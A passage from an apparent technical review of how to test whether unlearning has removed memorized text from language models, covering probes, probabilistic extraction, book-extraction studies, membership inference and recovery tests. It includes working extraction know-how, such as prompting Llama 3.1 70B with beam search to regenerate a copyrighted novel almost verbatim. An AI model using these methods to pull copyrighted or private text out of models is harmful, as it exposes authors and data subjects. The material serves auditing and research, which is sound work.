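They then tried larger weight changes, restricted to the parts of the model most involved in producing the forgotten text. With this version of NPO, the Harry Potter score stayed at zero after rounding to 4 bits, but the score on related material that the model was meant to keep fell from 57.0 to 46.1. Larger changes can prevent rounding from undoing unlearning, but they could be suppressing the text more strongly rather than removing it, so a zero score after rounding does not prove that the text is gone.

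### Reading a trace with a probe

Retraining and rounding find hidden text by making a model produce it. A probe looks for signs of memorization without generating anything. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes h, the list of numbers representing a token at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

s = w · h + b

The probe might predict "memorized" when its score s is positive and "not memorized" otherwise. Researchers train the probe's weights w and offset b on examples and leave the language model unchanged.

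Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, paired texts that models had memorized, such as the MIT software license, with paraphrases in the same style. With only one pair, a probe can tell the memorized text from its paraphrase by using particular words, so they trained it on all the pairs except one and tested it on the remaining pair. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, the probe was right 99% of the time. It did no better than chance at separating two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorized.

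That test used only eight texts, but another with 30 texts from the model's training data reached 96.5%. Some of the signal is unrelated to memorization, since an untrained Pythia network with random weights showed about three fifths of the average effect. Its signal was strongest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, so readings from later layers are better evidence of memorization.

#### A planted secret

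To test erasure, Rupa and Andy trained a tiny model with about 810,000 weights to complete a planted secret, a short string such as "88492". They then edited part of its attention mechanism until it almost never produced the secret. One training step on the secret brought its probability back above 90%, while the unedited model needed two.

The figure for the unedited model is odd because that model already gave the secret with a probability of 1.000 and had nothing to recover. Training on the secret can also teach it from scratch, so to show that the edited model still held the secret, the researchers would need to know how many steps a model never trained on it requires.

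Fine-tuning the edited model for 50 steps on other text that did not contain the secret did not bring the secret back. Its probability stayed below 0.3%, compared with below 1.6% for a model that started from random weights.

The probe still classified the edited model's representations with 100% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper itself describes a probe for a single secret elsewhere as "saturated by construction". With only one memorized example, there is no other secret to test the probe on.

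A version with nine secrets gives better evidence. Rupa and Andy took a model that had memorized the secrets and trained it to imitate one that never had. It stopped producing the secrets and predicted other text almost as well as before. The probe still reached 92% accuracy on it, compared with at most 66% on the model it imitated, so its earlier training had left a trace that no longer showed in its output.

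#### Reversing the trace

Rupa and Andy's own erasure method, probe-geometry alignment, trains a model to make this trace harder to read. At each chosen layer, it penalizes

(w · [h(memorized) − h(paraphrase)])²

where w is the direction that the probe uses, scaled to length 1. The penalty pushes the two representations together along that direction but leaves the others free, which helps to protect the model's other abilities. In Pythia-70M, the method made the tokens of memorized texts about 26 times less probable on average. By the paper's measure, the model kept 89% of its general ability.

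When the researchers trained a new probe on the last layer, it got every answer wrong. The method had reversed the trace without removing it, since a probe with no information about the answers would score about 50%, and an auditor could get 100% by reversing every answer this probe gave. An auditor who didn't check for this might mistake the 0% accuracy for proof of erasure.

A second version acted on the average representation of all the tokens in a text, not just the last one. A new linear probe then performed close to chance in the middle layers, but more flexible classifiers still reached up to 79% there, and the trace remained easy to read in the last layer. The researchers did not apply their relearning test to either version.

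#### Why a trace is not the text

The probe outputs only a yes or no for whether a text looks memorized. That output doesn't contain the wording, and even when it is yes, the model may be unable to reproduce the text.

Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M while the model was running. The memorization signal at that layer fell by three quarters, but the model still recited the texts, with each token at most about 11% less probable on average. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that text is gone. Text that leaves a strong trace may still be impossible to extract. The researchers suggest combining probes with extraction tests.

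They also found that a probe trained on texts Pythia-70M had memorized in pretraining scored at or near chance on a string they had fine-tuned into the same model. This was one small model, but the result is another reason not to assume that findings about a planted secret apply to a book from the pretraining data.

### Internal change and recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, measures how much unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its own weights. For each weight θᵢ, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts:

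Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

A large Fᵢ means that a small change to that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions for those texts. TRIAGE compares the full set of these values before and after unlearning and reports the relative change as a percentage.

The researchers then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much accuracy returned on questions about biological and cyber weapons. Versions with a larger internal change on the unlearned subject tended to recover more accuracy (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030), so a large internal change does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

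Part of the correlation probably reflects how much accuracy each version had lost. Three methods had barely changed the model or its answers, so there was almost nothing to recover. Among the versions that still worked normally on other subjects, RMU and a variant of it had lost the most accuracy and also regained the most, 27 and 30 percentage points. A fairer measure would be the share of lost accuracy each version recovered.

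Three other versions, including the one produced by gradient ascent, regained at most about 1 percentage point, but unlearning had damaged them so badly that they also failed on unrelated subjects. A tester who checked only whether the forgotten answers came back would have ranked these models among the best. The retraining test used multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether a larger internal change predicts the return of a memorized passage.

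## Tests that could show memorized text is gone

One successful extraction can prove that a passage is in a model's weights if the passage is long and distinctive and the prompt did not supply its wording. A failed attempt does not prove that the passage is absent, because the model may have refused, the opening used as a prompt may have been too short, or the passage may have been the model's second most likely output. In their 2026 paper on extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as memorized if it scores high enough on their test and draw no conclusion if it scores lower.

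Failed attempts to extract a passage are therefore not enough to show that it is gone. A developer can get better evidence by measuring how likely the model is to produce the passage and comparing that with the likelihood for a model that never saw it.

### How many tries a passage takes

The usual test makes one greedy attempt per passage and records a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this verdict with a probability. If a passage continues with the tokens z₁ to z₅₀, the chance that the model writes exactly those tokens in one try is

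p_z = p(z₁ | opening) × p(z₂ | opening, z₁) × … × p(z₅₀ | opening, z₁ … z₄₉)

A tester can calculate the probability of a passage without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

A single try fails with probability 1 − p_z, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To get the passage at least once with probability p, a user needs

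n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For a 95% chance of extracting the passage at least once (p = 0.95), the user needs 299 tries if p_z is 0.01. If unlearning makes the passage a hundred times less probable, so that p_z is 0.0001, the user needs 29,956. A test that makes one try per passage would then almost certainly miss the passage, even though it is still obtainable. At 50 tokens each, 29,956 tries produce about 1.5 million tokens, which a program can collect unattended.

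The hundredfold drop also reflects a fairly small change per token. For a 50-token passage, a p_z of 0.01 means the model gives each correct token a typical probability of 91%, and a p_z of 0.0001 means 83%.

The formula also gives an upper bound on p_z after a series of failures. After 299 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p_z is below about 1% for that prompt and those settings, but can't rule out a p_z of 0.01%.

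Greedy decoding can miss a passage that is quite easy to extract. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B wrote the first 36 tokens of a continuation correctly, but the correct 37th token was its second choice, so the greedy output diverged from the passage. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of writing the entire passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

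To see how much this matters overall, the researchers tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile.

| Model | Extractable in one greedy attempt | Extractable with unlimited sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The greedy test can rank models in the wrong order. It found more memorized emails in Pythia 1B than in GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated sampling found more in GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

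The extraction rate under greedy decoding can overstate how much a user can extract with only a few requests. With Pythia 2.8B, more than 17 tries per email were needed before the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate. A company can therefore reduce what its users extract by limiting requests, without changing the model.

The figures for unlimited sampling have a ceiling because the program sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any token of a passage ranks lower than 40th, p_z is zero and no number of tries will produce the passage. A p_z of zero therefore doesn't show that a passage has been removed, because an unlearning method could achieve it by pushing one token out of the top 40 and leaving the other 49 unchanged.

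Chance explains little of the text that repeated sampling finds. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on Enron emails from its training data and on emails it had never seen. Of the Enron emails, 4.4% had a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails.

### Books in models that anyone can download

Copyright disputes concern particular works, so averages over thousands of passages are of limited use. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated p_z throughout 200 books for 14 models with public weights in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They counted a target as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%.

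The table shows how much of two novels lay within targets above each of three higher thresholds. Both novels are in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in all three models' training data.

| Model | Book | p_z at least 1% | p_z at least 10% | p_z at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
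| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6%, but at the 0.1% threshold its coverage of the *Harry Potter* book was about 96%. The researchers gave this model only the opening prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a deterministic decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations at each step. They inserted chapter headings where the model tended to stop, and got a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

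A low score on a test for memorized text is evidence of removal only if the model scored high on the same test before unlearning. For example, Meta might run an unlearning method on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Llama would then pass a test for memorized text from the novel, but it would also have passed before the unlearning, so the result wouldn't show that the method had removed anything.

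The result can also depend on the prompt's length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Overlapping windows help detect one kind of shallow suppression, in which unlearning has made only the first word of a passage improbable. A window whose target starts at that word has a tiny p_z, but a later window with the word in its prompt has a p_z as high as before unlearning.

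All these figures come from base models, because the method works by having the model continue a text. An aligned model's score on the same windows would reflect the chat format and instruction tuning as well as memorization.

### Memorized but too improbable to sample

The 0.1% threshold is very cautious. As a control, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no target in the book had a p_z as high as one in a quadrillion, even with 800-token openings. A passage's p_z can therefore be far below the threshold for extraction and still be much too high for unseen prose.

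Cooper and colleagues used this range in a 2026 paper. They paired books from Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors and calculated p_z for every window in both. The highest value in the newer book shows how predictable that author's unseen prose can get, so any higher value in the older book is evidence of memorization. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

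By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries, or 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count. A passage with a p_z of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Suppose unlearning reduces a passage's p_z from 0.5 to 10⁻¹⁰. Users will almost never get the passage by sampling from that opening. But if the threshold, set by the most predictable passage of similar unseen prose, is 10⁻²¹, the memorized passage is still a hundred billion times more probable than the unseen one. The typical probability of each token has fallen from 99% to 63%, compared with 38% for the unseen passage. A publisher worried about what users can obtain might accept this result, but it would not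 satisfy a court asking whether the weights still hold the text.

The comparison requires suitable unseen text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the researchers' match for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama's training data. The researchers had to remove such quotations, which would have raised the threshold and hidden real memorization. Some books have no match because their author is dead, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories.

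When testers can draw many comparable passages at random, as from Wikipedia, they can also control the rate of false alarms. Cooper and colleagues score N unseen passages and calculate, for each suspect passage,

p̂ = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspected passage, p̂ is 0.001. A tester who treats this result as memorization will wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 unseen passages on average. The formula does not limit how often the tester misses a passage that the model has memorized.

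If a tester searches hard enough for a prompt, a model may output text it never saw in training, so even a successful result needs to be compared with results on such text. An earlier method searched for any string, however odd, that made a model output a given sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the string was shorter than the sentence. It found such a string for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues used the same method to make Llama 2 13B output a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

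### Indistinguishable from a model that never saw the text

The strictest standard requires that nobody be able to tell an unlearned model from one trained without the text, whatever statistical test they use. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the outcome of training. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, a description of Meta's auditing software, give the usual definition:

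Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is a randomized training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible results. Under the inequality, the probability of getting a result in S with the example is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11. If ε and δ are both zero, the example doesn't affect the probabilities.

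For unlearning, the left side refers to training on everything and then unlearning the text, and the right side refers to training from scratch without the text. Let S be the set of all models that give the sentence about the missing captain a probability above 1%. If training without the ferry story never produces a model in S, the right side is just δ, so the probability that unlearning produces one must be at most δ.

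The inequality must also hold with the two sides exchanged. Otherwise, a method could make the sentence extremely improbable and still pass. A model that is much less likely than ordinary models to produce one particular story is also easy to distinguish from them.

This standard is hard to meet and even harder to check. It applies to a procedure with random results, so a tester can't verify it by examining one finished model. The guarantee also weakens when the text is repeated. If one copy allows a factor of e^ε, ten copies allow e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 1, and a famous novel may occur far more than ten times. To guarantee a small ε, developers add noise during training, which Melis and colleagues warn often makes models much less useful.

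Auditors can estimate ε by attacking a model that has learned some planted examples. If the attack correctly flags a share TPR of the planted examples and wrongly flags a share FPR of examples that the model never saw, then

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

An attack that flags 10% of the planted examples and 1% of the others shows that ε is at least 2.3 when δ is zero. An attack that flags equal shares of both doesn't show that ε is small, because a better attack might succeed. Melis and colleagues estimated ε for image classifiers at 1.11 with one version of an attack and at 2.37 with a version that used more computation.

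### Reference models and planted passages

The practical substitute for the full standard is to train one reference model without the text and compare it with the unlearned model on a few chosen measures. Even this is usually infeasible for large models. In *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call retraining too expensive to be practical, especially if a developer has to repeat it for every removal request.

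Researchers can train matched pairs of models once and share them, as Wei and colleagues did in Hubble. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The passages with zero copies are therefore a fair control, because they do not differ systematically from the others in date, style or fame. The researchers also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that overlapped with the planted text, so the copy counts are accurate.

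Hubble's models learned the passages in pretraining, so they are a better test than models with secrets planted by fine-tuning, which may be easier to erase. The passages are still easier cases than a real novel. Each was inserted whole, as a separate document, and every copy was identical, whereas a popular book reaches a model in excerpts, quotations and misprinted editions. Hubble's models also trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

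### Recall, knowledge and privacy leakage

Lee and colleagues test unlearned models on the Harry Potter novels and on BBC news articles. Three of their measures concern what is left of the unwanted text:

- **Verbatim recall** gives the model the opening of each passage and averages the overlap (ROUGE-L) between its continuation and the original.
- **Knowledge** uses the same overlap score on answers to questions about the text. One question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is that there's more in the frying pan.
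- **Privacy leakage** estimates whether someone could tell that the model once trained on the text.

Privacy leakage depends on a membership test, which guesses from a model's probabilities whether it trained on a given passage. Text from the training data usually gets higher probabilities. The benchmark compares passages that the model should have forgotten with similar passages that it never saw, and summarizes the result as an AUC. With the signs that the benchmark uses, the AUC is the chance that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. A value of 0.5 means that the two groups look alike. The score is then

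PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. If every forgotten passage still looks more familiar than every unseen one, the unlearned model's AUC is 0 and the score is −100%. If gradient ascent has made every forgotten passage look stranger than every unseen one, the AUC is 1 and the score is +100%. An observer could identify the forgotten book in both cases.

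Lee and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced verbatim recall and knowledge to some extent, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the best at stopping verbatim recall, but it often left privacy leakage and sharply reduced the model's performance on related material.

Tests of verbatim recall and knowledge should also use the retrained model's score as the target, which is not zero. Researchers do not always do this. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a language model to design new unlearning objectives and tested them on TOFU's invented authors. A model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten gave answers with an average overlap of 0.39 with the correct ones, just by answering sensibly. The best new method reduced the overlap to 0.00, which the paper's results table ranks as the top score even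 though it overshoots the retrained model's 0.39.

### How reliable are membership tests?

Membership tests perform poorly on pretraining text. A strong version trains many reference models, some with a passage and some without it, and checks which group the tested model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled this test up to models with a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It worked better than chance, but its AUC, which is higher when the test is more successful, stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Other tests save compute by not training reference models, but the researchers describe these as brittle.

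*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tried one of the simpler tests on OLMo-2 1B, using only how well the model predicted each sentence. The AUC was 0.60, so given one sentence from the training data and one from outside it, the test would pick the right one six times out of ten. With an AUC this low, MUSE's formula would give an original model a score of only about −20%, making it look nearly clean before any unlearning.

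The same project began with a different idea, that memorized text resists unlearning. The researchers applied gradient ascent to sentences and measured how hard each was to forget. After they controlled for how well the model initially predicted each sentence, the AUC was 0.54 on one set and 0.40 on another, so resistance to unlearning provided no useful information.

These results do not undermine extraction as evidence, because a membership test has to detect any passage in the training data, including one the model saw once and barely learned. A memorized page of *Harry Potter* is much easier to detect, since the model assigns it a probability many orders of magnitude higher than a page of unseen prose.

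### Text that survives its own deletion

Retraining a model from scratch, which is supposed to settle whether memorized text is gone, removes only the text that the developer finds and deletes from the training data. In a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues, retrained models could still complete many of the sequences whose exact copies the researchers had removed. The models had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They had to produce only 25 tokens after a 25-token opening, so some completions were easier to guess than a standard 50-token one.

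The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. After the strictest filter, which removed any text sharing five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the few sequences that survived were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B, and many of the sequences it found were software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions.

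Liu and colleagues conclude that overlap with the training data is a poor way to define what a model has trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has in effect seen that text, so its ability to complete the text doesn't make extraction unreliable evidence. Either way, a reference model's training data should exclude near-duplicates too, and the developer should report how it searched for them.

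A second experiment shows how easily a search of training data can miss altered copies of a passage. Liu and colleagues chose passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens with random ones, and fine-tuned the models on them. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, yet even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce one passage in full.

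### How to read a recovery test

Fine-tuning can make a model better at guessing as well as bring hidden text back, so a tester should give the unlearned model and the reference model exactly the same fine-tuning and count only the difference between them. Invented figures for 200 forgotten passages show how this works:

| Passages completed, out of 200 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
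| Unlearned model | 0 | 46 |
| Reference model | 2 | 12 |

Someone who tested only the unlearned model would report that 46 passages had returned. But the reference model, which never trained on any of them, still completed 12, so only the difference of 34 is evidence of hidden text. This correction was large for two of the unlearning methods in Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays.

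The unlearned model and the reference model should be fine-tuned on the same examples in the same order, for the same number of steps, and tested with the same prompts afterward. A gap of two or three passages could be chance, so the tester should repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. The tester should also compare how quickly each model starts reproducing passages. If the unlearned model reproduces 12 passages after five steps and the reference model needs 500 steps to do the same, the unlearned model began with an advantage, even if both end up with the same score.

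Given how well models learned from damaged copies, searching the fine-tuning text for exact copies of the passages is not enough.

The absence of a gap can also mislead. Unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't recite anything. A tester can check this with a passage that both models memorized and nobody tried to remove, such as a common software license. If the unlearned model can't recite the license either, its failure on the targeted passages is weak evidence that they were removed. Even if it can recite the license, the result applies only to the fine-tuning text used. GPT-4o reproduced long passages of *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, but almost none after fine-tuning on machine-written stories.

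When no reference model exists, a tester can compare one model's results on the possibly memorized passages with its results on similar passages that can't have been in its training data, such as excerpts from recent novels by the same author. This control is weaker because a difference in results could come from the books themselves.

### What each test can show

In this table, a model passes if the result is what one would expect after removal.

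| Test | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt per passage | An API | The passage is not the model's first choice for that prompt | Repeated tries, other prompts, and text behind a refusal or filter |
| Many sampled attempts | An API and a large budget | After n failures, p_z is probably below 3/n for that prompt | Lower probabilities and other prompts |
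| p_z in overlapping windows | The probability of every token in a chosen text | No tested opening makes the passage likely | Other prompts and fine-tuning |
| Comparison with matched unseen text | The same, plus text that the model cannot have seen | The passage is no more probable than similar unseen text | Poor matches and fine-tuning |
| MUSE's three measures | Token probabilities and a reference model | Recall, knowledge and familiarity are close to the reference model's | Weak membership tests, fine-tuning and rounding the weights |
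| Fine-tuning compared with a reference model | Both models' weights, or a service that fine-tunes both | This fine-tuning gives the unlearned model no advantage | Other fine-tuning text and other ways to recover the passage |
| Probes of internal activations | The weights | This kind of probe finds no trace | Traces of another form |
| Retraining without the text | The training data and the means to train the model again | The deleted copies had no influence on the new weights | Near-duplicates that the search missed |

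An outsider with an ordinary API can run only the first two tests in the table. If the API also returns token probabilities for text the user supplies, the outsider can calculate p_z and compare it with the value for unseen text. If the company sells fine-tuning, the outsider can also run a recovery test, but will have to use unseen passages as the control because companies do not offer a reference model trained without a particular book. None of these tests can show whether a missing passage is absent from the weights or held back by a filter.

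Sampling also takes many requests. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a reliable estimate of a probability around 0.1% takes roughly 100,000 samples per passage. The paper's method gets a useful lower bound with about as much computation as 20 samples, but it needs the model's token probabilities. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 2,600 passages of 50 tokens. An outsider would have to send about 78 million requests to rule out a p_z of 0.0001 for each passage with 95% confidence, using a single opening per passage.
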